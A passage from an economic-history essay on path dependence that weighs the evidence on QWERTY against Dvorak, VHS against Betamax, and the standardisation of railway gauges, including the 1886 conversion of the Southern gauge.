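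The unnamed authors measured the two groups differently. For the Dvorak typists, they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY typists, three of whom had scored zero at the start, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging raises the measured starting speed of anyone who improves during the first four tests and lowers the measured final speed of anyone still improving at the end. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated from the report's footnotes that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. By their calculation, the real gain was at least 50 per cent, and correcting the end of the series would raise it further.

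Even a fair comparison of these two groups would have been hard to interpret. The Dvorak typists scored well above average for dexterity but started out typing slowly, so they had plenty of room to improve on any keyboard. The report gives no dexterity scores for the QWERTY group and does not explain how the Navy chose those typists. It also mentions two earlier trials but sets them aside as unfair tests.

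Dvorak was a lieutenant commander and the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies. Earle Strong, a Pennsylvania State University professor who later ran his own trial, reported that Dvorak had conducted the 1944 experiment. Dvorak owned the patent and had received at least $130,000 from the Carnegie Commission for Education for his earlier research. That research was no stronger than the 1944 experiment. In one comparison, the pupils taught on Dvorak's keyboard came from the seventh and eighth grades of the University of Chicago's laboratory school, while the QWERTY pupils came from ordinary high schools.

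The claim that retraining paid for itself in ten days also fits badly with David's mechanism. He argued that employers were reluctant to retrain typists because the typists might then leave. But few would leave within ten days, so almost any large office could have profited from retraining its staff. If the Navy was right, thousands of employers missed an easy gain for decades. The Navy did order several thousand Dvorak machines, according to Galbraith and Kay, but the Treasury blocked the purchase.

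In 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, sponsored a more careful trial under Strong's direction. Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak's layout, which took about 100 hours, and compared them with ten others who had extra practice on QWERTY. The Dvorak typists were less accurate in both one-minute and five-minute tests. Strong advised against adoption, and the government kept QWERTY. Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a sympathetic review of Liebowitz and Margolis's work, notes that almost every writer on the subject, including David, had ignored this trial. Liebowitz and Margolis also thought the trial had flaws. Two groups of ten are enough to rule out a difference as large as the Navy reported, but typists vary so much that the trial could easily have missed an advantage of a few per cent.

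Later measurements mostly find that Dvorak's layout is a few per cent faster than QWERTY. In *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, Norman and Fisher (1981) simulated expert typing on a computer, and Dvorak's layout was fastest, by about 5 per cent. Some alphabetical layouts were within 2 per cent of QWERTY. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Lewin reports one explanation from that literature, which is that the brain limits typing speed more than finger travel does, so a layout that reduces finger travel gains little.

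West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, argued that no earlier study had separated the effect of the keyboard from differences between typists. He therefore had the same eight experienced QWERTY typists, with speeds from 45 to 81 words a minute, type common two-letter combinations on both layouts. They were 4.0 per cent faster on Dvorak's. This is the best-controlled design of these studies, but the sample is small, and typing letter pairs differs from typing ordinary text.

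Some estimates fall outside this range. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman, whose simulation had given 5 per cent, later told Puffert that recent studies had found QWERTY about 10 per cent slower than Dvorak's layout and other alternatives. Galbraith and Kay, by contrast, argue that QWERTY is the better layout because its users more often type successive letters with alternate hands, which speeds them up. They checked the ten most common letter pairs and five most common triplets in English, and QWERTY did better than Dvorak's layout and three others. This is weaker evidence than direct timings because it covers only fifteen letter combinations and one component of speed.

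Learning a new layout also takes time. *Analysis of Alternative Keyboards Using Learning Curves* (2009) timed sixteen people as they typed the same passage repeatedly. They took 40 seconds on QWERTY but still took 181 seconds on their fifth attempt with the Dvorak keyboard. Their Dvorak time fell by about a fifth with each doubling of practice. If that rate held, they would have had to type the passage more than 400 times to match their QWERTY speed.

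If 100 hours of training on Dvorak's layout made a typist 5 per cent faster, she would recover the time after roughly 2,100 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work. The training might be worthwhile for someone who typed all day for a whole career, but hardly for anybody else. An employer who paid for it would have to keep her for more than a year to break even. Puffert defends David on other points but agrees with Liebowitz and Margolis that switching costs exceed the benefits.

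He doesn't agree that this settles the debate. He reads the remark about the "wrong system" as a minor part of David's argument, and says David never claimed that anyone could have remedied the mistake at an acceptable price. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, takes the opposite view. He thinks the issue is whether QWERTY is a third-degree case, an outcome that people regret and could have avoided, and that a new defence of David by Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl failed because it misread Liebowitz and Margolis. On the evidence about speed, QWERTY is not a third-degree case. It is a second-degree case if one accepts a loss of about 5 per cent, and a first-degree case if the loss is zero.

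### Whether another layout could have won

Popular histories date QWERTY's victory to 25 July 1888, when a court stenographer named Frank McGurrin beat Louis Taub in a typing contest in Cincinnati. McGurrin had memorised the QWERTY keyboard of his Remington, while Taub hunted for the keys on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. In this story, McGurrin's choice of typewriter plays the same role as the dog on Arthur's island.

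Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typing contests were common, that several makers claimed the speed record, and that typists on other keyboards won some of the best-known events, so the Cincinnati contest alone cannot have made QWERTY the standard. They also described how typewriter makers competed hard over every feature of their machines, and inferred that makers adopted QWERTY because it worked as well as anything available. A firm with a better keyboard could have offered lessons along with its typewriters, so a lack of trained typists need not have held it back.

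Puffert accepts the evidence about contests but thinks it doesn't address David's argument. David used the contest only to show that touch typing worked, at a time when teachers offered it only for QWERTY. The loop between typists and offices would have operated without any contest. Liebowitz and Margolis established that makers could have trained typists on other layouts but gave no evidence that makers did so in the decisive years, whereas David had shown that independent schools and manuals taught QWERTY. Knowing how much early instruction came from manufacturers and how much from independent teachers would do most to settle the dispute, but neither side has established this.

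In 2013 the economist Neil Kay published an article in *Research Policy* arguing that QWERTY would win every time if history were rerun, and he developed the case in two discussion papers. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* explains how Sholes could have cured the jamming. The typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the ones that jammed. Because 26 of the 44 bars carried letters and the rest carried digits and punctuation, some letters had to hang side by side. According to Kay, Sholes put letters next to each other only if they rarely follow one another in English. On a Remington of 1896 the row of neighbouring letters runs QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK, and it is hard to think of words that contain any two adjacent letters from it.

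Kay tested the idea by counting how often these awkward pairs occur in *A Tale of Two Cities*, then how often they would have occurred if the same machine had used another layout.

| Layout on the 1896 Remington | Neighbouring bars used in succession | Roughly once every |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 times | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 times | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 times | 14 words |

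These counts are good evidence that somebody designed QWERTY to prevent jams. Kay adds, in *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, that two later patents by Sholes make sense together only if he was applying the same rule to a new machine. The counts also weaken the belief that Sholes wanted to slow typists down, and his letters, which Galbraith and Kay read in the Densmore papers in Milwaukee, often concern speed. In 1877 he worked out that 60 words a minute allows a sixth of a second for each letter, so a machine that wasted a twelfth of a second on each would lose half its output. Galbraith and Kay also argue that Sholes and Densmore kept the rule as a trade secret, but their main evidence is that the two men hardly ever mention the layout in hundreds of documents, which could also mean they thought it unimportant. The layout's origin is still disputed, and Language Log's *QWERTY forever*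 quotes a Smithsonian article, updated in 2025, which notes that some trace it to the telegraph instead.

*Research Policy* published comments on Kay's paper by Arthur, Stephen Margolis and Jean-Philippe Vergne. Arthur thought the QWERTY debate had become a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. Margolis praised Kay's work and suggested applying his method to other countries' keyboards. Kay did so and found that the German, French and Italian variants each suited their own language at least as well as any of the others would have. German typewriters, for example, swap Y and Z, which puts a different letter's typebar between those of A and S. Kay counts Vergne's earlier work among the writing that emphasizes deliberate design over accident. He also cites a laboratory experiment in which groups never got stuck on the worse of two platforms.

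The title of Kay's article claims more than his evidence supports. David never said that the layout was an accident, and in his account Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from clashing. David's claim about chance concerns the next twenty years, when a keyboard designed for one jam-prone machine became standard on all the others. Kay's counts compare QWERTY with an alphabetical layout and with one that did not exist until the 1930s. The rival that mattered in 1890 was the Ideal keyboard, which came on machines with no typebars to jam, so the counts have no bearing on it. To show that QWERTY would always win, Kay would need to show that Remington's kind of machine would always have led the market when people began to learn touch typing.

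A typewriter that seldom jammed had a real advantage over others with typebars, and if typists and offices favored Remington, most inventors of touch typing would have learned on a Remington. But the company's typewriter business nearly failed in 1878, before the market had grown, when its lead was a few thousand machines. A bankruptcy that year would have been the kind of small event Arthur had in mind, and it would have left the field to other designs. Galbraith and Kay also acknowledge that Sholes could have stopped the jams with other arrangements, for instance by swapping V with J. They tried ten such swaps, and none made typists alternate hands more than QWERTY did. So even if Remington had won in a rerun of history, the keyboard might have been slightly different.

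Kay had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) used probability theory and electronic searches of texts and found the results "strongly supportive" of David and Arthur. The change of view is smaller than it seems, because a careful solution to a problem that lasted about 25 years has determined the layout of keyboards for more than a century since. That is dependence on history whether or not chance played any part in the solution.

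### Why people still use it

Typewriters that let typists see their work took over from about 1900, though Remington kept making its blind typewriter until 1915. The newer machines could still jam if two type bars reached the paper together, but the order of the bars in the ring no longer mattered as much. IBM's golf-ball typewriter of 1961 had no type bars. Today anyone can change the layout of a computer keyboard with free software, but hardly anyone does. Phones also display QWERTY, even though people type on them with their thumbs.

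Galbraith and Kay argue that QWERTY no longer depends on its history, because users who can switch and don't must be content with it. David had already doubted in 1985 that many people would use the switch that converted the Apple IIc's keyboard to Dvorak. Typists' existing skills and their need, as Puffert puts it, to find a compatible keyboard wherever they go had always been bigger obstacles to changing than the hardware.

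If only the habits of trained typists protected QWERTY, it would have faded as they retired, because children learning to type have nothing to unlearn and could start on a layout 4 or 5 per cent faster. But each new generation learns QWERTY because it is on every keyboard they are likely to use, so the standard persists.

Many people also have little reason to want a better keyboard. Galbraith and Kay cite a study of 168,000 volunteers in which the largest group was slow, careful typists, who would hardly notice a gain of a few per cent. Self-taught typists in the same study, using whichever fingers they liked, were almost as fast as trained ones. So QWERTY persists partly because switching would be difficult and partly because there is little to gain. Its long survival doesn't show how strong the lock-in is, because no rival has ever been good enough to test it. If someone devised a keyboard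 that doubled typing speed, we could not tell from QWERTY's history whether it would last another century or disappear within ten years.

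## VHS against Betamax

Nobody owned the QWERTY layout, and no rival ever overtook it. In home video recorders, firms owned both main formats and spent heavily on promoting them, and Betamax, which began with the whole market, lost it to VHS. A format fixes the size of the cassette and how the machine records pictures on the tape, so a cassette recorded on one kind of machine won't play on the other. Sony introduced Betamax, or Beta, in 1975. The Victor Company of Japan (JVC), a largely independent subsidiary of the large electronics company Matsushita, followed with VHS in 1976.

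### How Sony lost its lead

*Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces the rivalry to an earlier compromise. In 1970 Sony, Matsushita and JVC agreed to share their video patents and to support one cassette recorder, the U-Matic. Schools bought it, but it was too big and expensive for homes. Sony's engineers believed they had given up a better design to suit the others and did not want to do so again. Beta and VHS turned out so alike because the companies had shared their patents.

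Sony began preparing its factories for the Betamax in the autumn of 1974, before it had persuaded anyone else to adopt the format. It showed the machine to the American company RCA in September and to Matsushita and JVC by December. The main complaint was that it recorded for only one hour. RCA had tested 200 recorders of its own design with American customers and concluded that nothing under two hours would sell. Sony launched the Betamax anyway, in Japan in the spring of 1975 at 229,800 yen (about $800) and in the United States the following February.

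JVC launched VHS in October 1976 with a two-hour cassette. Sony's two-hour machine came five months later and was incompatible with its one-hour Betamax. By then most of the large Japanese manufacturers had chosen a format. Matsushita, Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi backed VHS, while Toshiba, Sanyo and the American television maker Zenith backed Beta.

RCA had not yet chosen a format. In February 1977 it asked Matsushita for a machine that could record for at least three hours, long enough for a football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers and within two months had a four-hour recorder, which it achieved by slowing the tape and narrowing the recording tracks, as Sony had done to go from one hour to two. RCA put the machine on sale that summer for $1,000, and Zenith cut the price of its Beta machine to $996. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, VHS was outselling Beta in the United States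 within months.

Worldwide, VHS took the lead in 1978, as the production figures collected by Cusumano and colleagues show.

| Year | Beta machines made | VHS machines made | Beta's share | Longest Beta recording | Longest VHS recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20,000 | none | 100% | 1 hour | – |
| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 61% | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 1977 | 424,000 | 339,000 | 56% | 2 hours | 4 hours |
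| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 1979 | 851,000 | 1,336,000 | 39% | 4.5 hours | 6 hours |

By the end of 1978, manufacturers had made about 2.5 million machines in the two formats, roughly 1 per cent of the 240 million they would make by the end of 1988. VHS therefore took the lead when nearly all eventual buyers had yet to choose a format.

Beta's output grew every year until 1984, when it reached 6 million machines, but VHS output that year was 23.5 million. Liebowitz and Margolis put Beta's world share in 1983 at 12 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the production figures. Those figures are probably more reliable because they break output down by year and manufacturer. Zenith switched to VHS in the spring of 1984. In 1988, when Beta's share had fallen to 0.3 per cent, Sony began selling VHS recorders too.

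### Whether the better format lost

Arthur used the contest as a simple example of increasing returns in a 1990 article for *Scientific American*. In his account, the two formats came out at about the same time with roughly equal market shares, which then rose and fell with luck and corporate manoeuvring. Eventually VHS gained a large enough lead for increasing returns to secure its win. Shops stocked more rental films in the format that more customers owned, which led new customers to buy machines for that format. Arthur added that if Beta was technically better, as people said, then the market had not chosen the best outcome. Retellings tend to omit this condition. IIASA, for example, calls Beta the better technology without qualification in its account of his work.

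Arthur's description of how the competition began is wrong. Beta had the market to itself for well over a year and was still ahead in total machines made at the end of 1977. Beta lost anyway, so an early lead is not always enough to win a market.

The belief that Beta had the better picture is also doubtful. Liebowitz and Margolis quote a 1989 review by Klopfenstein, who reported that technical experts had found no such advantage. Of four tests by *Consumer Reports*, two favoured VHS, one favoured Beta and one found no difference. Cusumano and colleagues think that VHS certainly did not have the better picture and that Beta may have, but they conclude that neither format ever had more than a brief advantage in features, price or picture quality.

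The two formats did differ in cassette size. Sony wanted a cassette as small as a paperback, so that people could carry it easily. Matsushita had already failed with a machine whose tapes ran for 30 minutes, and thought buyers would want to record whole films. Running the tape more slowly gives a longer recording but a worse picture. The larger VHS cassette held more tape, so the tape could run faster for a recording of the same length. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that VHS always offered the better combination of picture quality and playing time, and that it won because buyers cared more about playing time than about a compact cassette.

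Puffert suggests that VHS's playing-time advantage may have mattered for only the few years when Sony's cassettes could not hold a football game, but may have settled the market for much longer. Liebowitz replied in 2002 that the larger VHS cassette was a permanent advantage. That is true of the engineering, but the advantage presumably mattered less to buyers once both machines could record a whole evening's television. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves acknowledged that staying with Beta, which could record for five hours by the early 1980s, might not have done the market much harm.

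The early purchases are the most informative, because fewer of those buyers had reason to care what other people owned. Blank cassettes were easy to find in either format, and in the late 1970s three-quarters of American owners bought no prerecorded tapes. These early buyers moved the American market from Beta to VHS, which is good evidence that many of them liked what VHS offered. It doesn't prove that they chose VHS for its recording time, since RCA also had a familiar name and a large network of dealers.

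### Licences, factories and film rental

Cusumano and colleagues attribute the result mainly to how the two sponsors treated other manufacturers. In July 1975 Hitachi asked for a licence to make the Betamax, and Sony refused, saying the machine was not yet perfected. Sony still hoped to win over Matsushita. It also did not want to build recorders for other companies to sell under their own names, as its chairman, Akio Morita, said publicly in early 1976. He later admitted that Sony should have worked harder to assemble a "family" of firms around the format.

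JVC was a much smaller company and could not be so particular. It supplied finished machines to Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi until they could make their own, let partners help refine the design, and did the same for European brands that had given up on an older Philips recorder. By 1983–84, about 40 firms were selling VHS machines and 12 Beta.

Matsushita provided the factories for VHS. In 1978 the VHS manufacturers could make 126,000 machines a month and the Beta manufacturers 65,000, so VHS had 66 per cent of capacity and 60 per cent of that year's production. Demand exceeded supply in the first years, so VHS's lead in 1978 may reflect manufacturing capacity as much as buyers' preferences, and annual totals cannot show how much each contributed.

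The alliance and playing time partly overlap as explanations. The four-hour machine existed because RCA demanded it and Matsushita had the engineers and factories to supply it. JVC's staff opposed the change because they thought it spoiled the picture.

Increasing returns affected manufacturers and distributors before they mattered much to households. General Electric, Sylvania, Magnavox and Curtis Mathes adopted VHS in 1977 after RCA did, because they thought RCA's format would probably dominate the American market. Each brand that joined gave the next one more reason to expect VHS to win.

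Film rental came later. In 1978 RCA gave every buyer of its recorders two free films from a company called Magnetic Video, which went on to build capacity to make 2.4 VHS tapes for each Beta tape. By 1980, on one estimate, VHS accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of American cassette dealers' revenue. The business was still small and few people foresaw its growth, but sales and rentals doubled each year from 1982 to 1986. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won without film sales and rentals, but they also think the rental shops ended Beta's chance of surviving as a second format for people who recorded broadcasts or made home films.

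Puffert reads this history as path dependence in which firms acted purposefully. Sony and JVC chose their strategies without knowing how the market would develop, and their choices set the competition on one course when it could have taken another. He thinks Liebowitz and Margolis were wrong to treat strategy as the opposite of path dependence, and in this case he seems to be right. A firm can have good reasons for turning down a licensee, but the refusal can matter far more than the firm expected because other firms copy one another's choices.

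His account does not explain why so many manufacturers in 1977 expected a single format to win. Rosenbloom told Puffert that they largely foresaw the market for prerecorded films, but that fits poorly with the evidence in Rosenbloom's own article. In that article, forecasters expected sales of recorders to level off, and one leading American firm decided as late as 1982 that consumers would not accept tape rental. Manufacturers may instead have wanted to use the same format as RCA, whatever they thought about films.

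Liebowitz and Margolis also argue against chance on the grounds that buyers switched to VHS in the United States, Europe and Japan, and an accident should not repeat itself in separate markets. But the markets were not independent, because the same Japanese companies supplied all three with the same factories and cassettes. An early decision by Matsushita in favour of Beta would have changed the contest everywhere at once.

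### Measuring the network effect

Economists have tried to estimate how much of VHS's success came from its having more users. Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, studied American sales and found that the size of each format's user base had a significant effect. He estimated that the effect was large enough that Beta would probably have dominated the American market in 1985 if Sony had pushed its recorders aggressively at the start.

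Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, modelled buyers' choices together with manufacturers' pricing in the American market from 1981 to 1988. Depending on the year, VHS's network advantage explained at least 70.3 to 86.8 per cent of the logarithm of the ratio of VHS to Beta sales. In the early 1980s, most of this advantage came from buyers expecting VHS to grow faster.

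The logarithm makes the percentages hard to picture. In a simple model of this type, a buyer's benefit rises with the logarithm of the number of users, a form that *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (2025) describes as widely adopted and traces to Ohashi among others. The model then takes the following shape:

log (VHS sales ÷ Beta sales) = q + g × log (VHS users ÷ Beta users)

Here q is whatever favours VHS other than its number of users, such as price, playing time or brand, and g is the strength of the network effect. If VHS outsells Beta four to one in some year, and the network term accounts for 70.3 per cent of the logarithm of that ratio, VHS would still outsell Beta by about 1.5 to 1 without the network term. If the network term accounts for 86.8 per cent, the remaining ratio is 1.2 to 1. Park's percentages are minimums, so the advantage VHS had for other reasons could be smaller than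 these ratios imply, or zero.

The formula depends on the ratio of users, whereas Arthur's model depended on the difference. This helps to explain how VHS caught up. By the end of 1977 manufacturers had made 619,000 Beta machines and 449,000 VHS machines, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. They made nearly 1.5 million more machines in 1978, so a modest preference for VHS among new buyers could quickly erase Beta's lead. The same ratio among 20 million machines would have taken far longer to undo.

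Neither study covers the period when Sony lost its lead. Ohashi's data begin in 1978, after VHS had passed Beta in the United States, and Park's begin in 1981. Their results are therefore much better evidence of how VHS's lead grew than of how it began.

Estimates of this kind can also overstate the network effect. If VHS had some lasting attraction that the researcher did not measure, it would have gained users year after year for that reason, and its growing user base would look like the cause of its sales. I don't expect this to account for effects as large as Park's, but it is a reason not to treat the exact figures as reliable.

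Even a perfect estimate of g would not show that the worse format won. g measures how much buyers gain from joining a larger group, and it would be the same whether that group had picked the better machine or the worse one. In Arthur's first table, too, each new adopter adds as much to A as to B. To show that the market chose badly, one would need to compare the two formats with equal numbers of users, and there the evidence suggests a small advantage for VHS or none for either. A strong network effect does, however, weaken the argument that VHS sales in the mid-1980s show people preferred its cassette, because by then many were buying the machine for the films.

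The estimates do support the view that the early outcome was contingent. If Ohashi is right, a different strategy at Sony could have produced a different standard. His result should be read with some caution, because Matsushita usually matched Sony's new features within months and might have answered a more aggressive Sony with lower prices. In a second article, *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, Park (2004) examined whether Sony could have recovered later. Sony's actual efforts only temporarily interrupted the drift to VHS, but Park's simulations showed no critical mass beyond which VHS was safe. Beta's sponsor could have reversed the process with a large enough advantage, and the size it needed depended on the gap in users and on buyers' expectations. In Arthur's model, by contrast, lock-in is permanent once an absorbing barrier is reached, because no one can pay to reverse it.

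### The end of VHS

No rival tape format displaced VHS. Philips tried in 1980 with the V-2000, a machine that was technically impressive but expensive and late. DVD displaced VHS from the late 1990s. Electronics companies had agreed on a common DVD standard before DVDs went on sale, which, as Puffert notes, avoids a contest between formats.

Films were also much cheaper to buy on disc. Studios had long priced many VHS releases for rental shops, which could earn the money back over many customers. *Price Discrimination, Copyright Law, and Technological Innovation* gives the example of *The Green Mile*, which went on sale the same day at $107.95 on VHS and $24.95 on DVD. A household could buy a DVD player and keep its VHS recorder and tapes, so one choice did not exclude the other, as Page argued it must for an early lead to matter so much. The stock of VHS films and machines had been enough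 to drive out Beta, a similar product, but it gave VHS little protection against DVD.

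## Railway gauges and Britain's small coal wagons

A railway wagon has to fit the track it runs on, whereas a household could own two kinds of video player. A railway's gauge is the distance between the inner faces of its two rails. On more than half the world's railways this is 4 ft 8½ in, almost exactly the gauge of some horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle in the eighteenth century. Railways have changed gauge many times, sometimes over thousands of miles at once, so their history shows both how a lock-in forms and how organised groups escape one.

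### From the coal tramways to the world

George Stephenson, an engineer who had tested early steam locomotives on the Newcastle tramways, later built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. It opened in 1830 and was the first railway designed only for steam. He kept the tramways' gauge of 4 ft 8 in but added half an inch to give the wheels more room. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (2001), Stephenson gave no particular thought to which gauge was best. His son Robert later told a parliamentary commission that his father had "adopted" the gauge already used in his home region. A rival team for the contract had planned a gauge of 5 ft 6 in.

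The lines that branched off the Liverpool and Manchester used its gauge so that trains could run from one line to another. Stephenson and his pupils took it to other parts of Britain and to the Continent, and engineers elsewhere copied it as the best practice of the day. From the late 1830s some builders preferred broader gauges, which left more room for powerful engines. From the 1860s others preferred narrow ones, which allowed sharper curves in mountains. By then, builders could usually establish a new gauge only where there were few railways.

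| Gauge | Share of world railways, 2000 | Main regions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ft 8½ in | 58.2% | Europe, North America, China, Middle East |
| 5 ft | 12.8% | Former Soviet Union, Finland, Mongolia |
| 3 ft 6 in | 9.0% | Southern Africa, Japan, New Zealand |
| 1 metre | 8.8% | East Africa, South-East Asia, Brazil |
| 5 ft 6 in | 7.0% | India, Pakistan, Argentina, Spain and Portugal |

Most railway engineers today would choose a somewhat broader gauge than Stephenson's, though they don't expect the gain to be large. In 1978 the president of the Burlington Northern, a large American railway, said that if he could start again he would put the rails at least six feet apart. Another authority, writing at about the same time, thought Stephenson's gauge was close to the best for general service.

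Stephenson's gauge has outlasted all the track he laid, so durable equipment alone cannot explain its survival. When track wears out, the new track has to fit the existing wagons, and new wagons have to fit the existing track. Railways almost never replace both at once. A company that did so would scrap equipment with years of life left, and would lose through traffic unless its neighbours changed too.

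### How North America got nine gauge regions

Many American engineers visited the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, and most copied its gauge exactly. Some concluded only that the rails should be about five feet apart. Between 1830 and 1832, North American builders introduced four gauges within 3½ inches of one another. They saw little harm in this, because the early lines linked a city to its hinterland or one waterway to another, and few people expected a national network. An anonymous writer who did expect one predicted "an infinitude of vexations, transfers and delays" in the *American Rail-road Journal* of January 1832. The writer thought that laws in two or three states would probably be enough to prevent this, but nobody took the advice. David had this kind of opportunity in mind when he distinguished avoiding a mistake from escaping one.

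Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000) describes how the first line in a new area usually took the gauge its chief engineer had used before, and later lines nearly always matched a neighbour. Most of the first lines in the South had Stephenson's gauge, but a railway from Charleston to Hamburg in South Carolina used 5 ft, partly because it was a round number. Charleston's merchants promoted a route west from that line. The route reached the Mississippi at Memphis in 1857, and other towns built lines to join it. None of the South's Stephenson-gauge lines grew into a large network, so 5 ft became the Southern standard.

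Ohio got its gauge of 4 ft 10 in because the promoters of the Mad River and Lake Erie Railroad laid their track to fit a locomotive they had bought. The engine was left over from a cancelled New Jersey order, and they reportedly bought it because its whistle impressed them. Other companies chose different gauges deliberately. The New York and Erie built at 6 ft, partly because its engineers thought a broad gauge was better and partly because its promoters wanted to keep their traffic from moving onto other lines.

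By the mid-1860s there were nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge. Stephenson's gauge accounted for 87 per cent of new mileage in the late 1830s but only 44 per cent in the early 1860s, and its share of all track in service fell from 80 to 55 per cent. Goods had to change trains at each break of gauge, where two gauges met. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) reports that in the 1850s each break delayed a through shipment by a full day. By the 1870s, steam hoists could lift a car off one set of wheels and onto another, but they handled only eight to ten cars an hour, according to the Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*. The mismatched cars also damaged the track and had to run slowly to avoid tipping over on curves.

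To study how much of such a pattern could come from chance, Puffert adapted Arthur's model of competing technologies to a map. He simulated 256 railway lines on a grid, built in random order. Each line's choice of gauge depended on its own preference for broad or narrow and on the benefit of matching its neighbours and joining a large network. Once all the lines were built, any of them could pay to convert. In one run, 176 lines ended up with the broad gauge and 80 with the narrow. He then repeated the run with preferences shifted towards the narrow gauge by one ten-thousandth of their range. The shift directly changed only one line's choice, but that line now connected two narrow-gauge regions instead of two broad-gauge ones, and the whole simulated continent ended up with the narrow gauge.

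In Puffert's simulations, when the two gauges were equally popular, one of them became the standard everywhere in 79 per cent of 1,600 runs. In another set of runs, the gauge of the first line became the standard in 57 per cent of cases and the other gauge in 24 per cent. Even when engineers preferred the narrow gauge for three-quarters of the lines, the broad gauge became the standard in 5 per cent of runs. The simulated grid has only two gauges and no cities, mountains or main routes, so these percentages don't give the odds for any real continent. But they show that the winning gauge is poor evidence of what most engineers wanted.

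### The Gauge Act and the Civil War

In his critique of gradual AI scenarios, Jedlička cites railway gauges as examples of a single decision or event steering a whole industry. He says that Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled the country's gauge dispute, and that the Union's victory in the Civil War largely made Stephenson's gauge the American standard. Neither claim fits Puffert's evidence well.

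Britain's dispute was over the Great Western Railway, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel built west of London with a 7 ft gauge. Brunel thought railways needed a broad gauge to develop fully and that his system would exchange little traffic with others. By 1845 the breaks of gauge had become a public issue. After an inquiry, Parliament restricted the spread of the broad gauge beyond the Great Western's system but let the company keep it. The Great Western laid a third rail on main routes so trains of both gauges could use them, took over many Stephenson-gauge lines, and converted its broad-gauge track in stages between 1868 and 1892. The Act probably helped, because a gauge confined to one region is easier to abandon. But the conversion was complete only 46 years after the Act, and Puffert attributes it mainly to the company having come to own lines of both gauges.

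The claim about the Civil War is weaker. Puffert calculated how much of the continent's railway mileage a train could reach, on average, without a break of gauge.

| Year | 1855 | 1860 | 1865 | 1870 | 1875 | 1880 | 1885 | 1890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share reachable | 17% | 18% | 18% | 42% | 55% | 65% | 68% | 90% |

The jump after 1865 came mainly from new links between three separate regions that already used Stephenson's gauge, so it supports Jedlička less than it might seem to. The first link ran through southern Ontario, where two American railways paid a substantial share of the cost of adding a third rail to Canada's Great Western Railway. Meanwhile, the mileage of the defeated South's gauge more than doubled between 1865 and 1885, and nearly 1,000 miles of the increase came from lines that converted from other gauges.

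Politics did affect the gauge of one important American line, the first transcontinental railway. Congress left the choice to President Lincoln, who chose 5 ft, the gauge of the Confederate states, on an engineer's advice. Midwestern railways and their eastern allies wanted the gauge they already used, 4 ft 8½ in, and persuaded Congress to specify it instead.

Most of the remaining pressure to adopt a common gauge came from traffic. By 1870 about half the bulk grain moving from the Midwest to the East went by rail. Most of it started and finished on Stephenson's gauge but crossed Ohio or Ontario on another, so those regions had the most to gain from converting and did so early. Engineers seldom debated the merits of the gauges by then, and Puffert found none who thought the merits should decide the continental standard. Puffert considers a much earlier event, Stephenson's appointment to the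 Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the most crucial accident in the history of gauge. That appointment would have supported Jedlička's argument better than the war does.

### Thirteen thousand miles in 36 hours

The South was the last large region to convert, starting with lines on its edge. In July 1881 the Illinois Central, which also ran trains north of the Ohio River, changed its 548-mile line to New Orleans. A connecting railway followed in 1882 and another in 1885. These changes created new breaks of gauge inside the South and made it harder for the remaining lines to compete for through traffic. In 1885 the managers of the major lines began to discuss converting together, and a conference in February 1886 set the dates as 31 May and 1 June.

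According to *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886 Part 3*, an account reproduced by Chest of Books, one company rehearsed the change by converting about 200 miles between Rome, Georgia, and Selma, Alabama, a week early, and sent men from other divisions to watch and help. It spent the last two days before the change clearing freight from the line. On the morning of 31 May trains stopped across the region, and over the next 36 hours crews narrowed 13,000 miles of track by three inches. They converted another 1,500 miles of branches and sidings within a few days. The new gauge was 4 ft 9 in, to match the powerful Pennsylvania Railroad, and trains built for 4 ft 8½ in could run on it.

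The companies paid for the work themselves. One estimate puts the cost at $150 a mile for track and rolling stock together, or about $2 million for the 13,000 miles. Changing the gauge was cheap in America because crews had usually spiked the rails straight to wooden ties, so they could often pull the spikes, push one rail over and spike it down again. On Brunel's system most rails lay on long timbers buried in the ground, so converting them cost more and disrupted more trains.

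The southern railways that changed gauge were running a cartel, which popular accounts usually omit. They and the region's steamship lines had formed the Southern Railway & Steamship Association in 1875, after a series of price wars. The association set prices, gave each carrier a fixed share of the traffic on competitive routes, posted agents at stations to record shipments, and made members deposit 20 per cent of their revenue to cover any traffic above their share. Gross argues that the cartel gave the companies a place to agree on the change and, by keeping prices up, a way to recover the cost.

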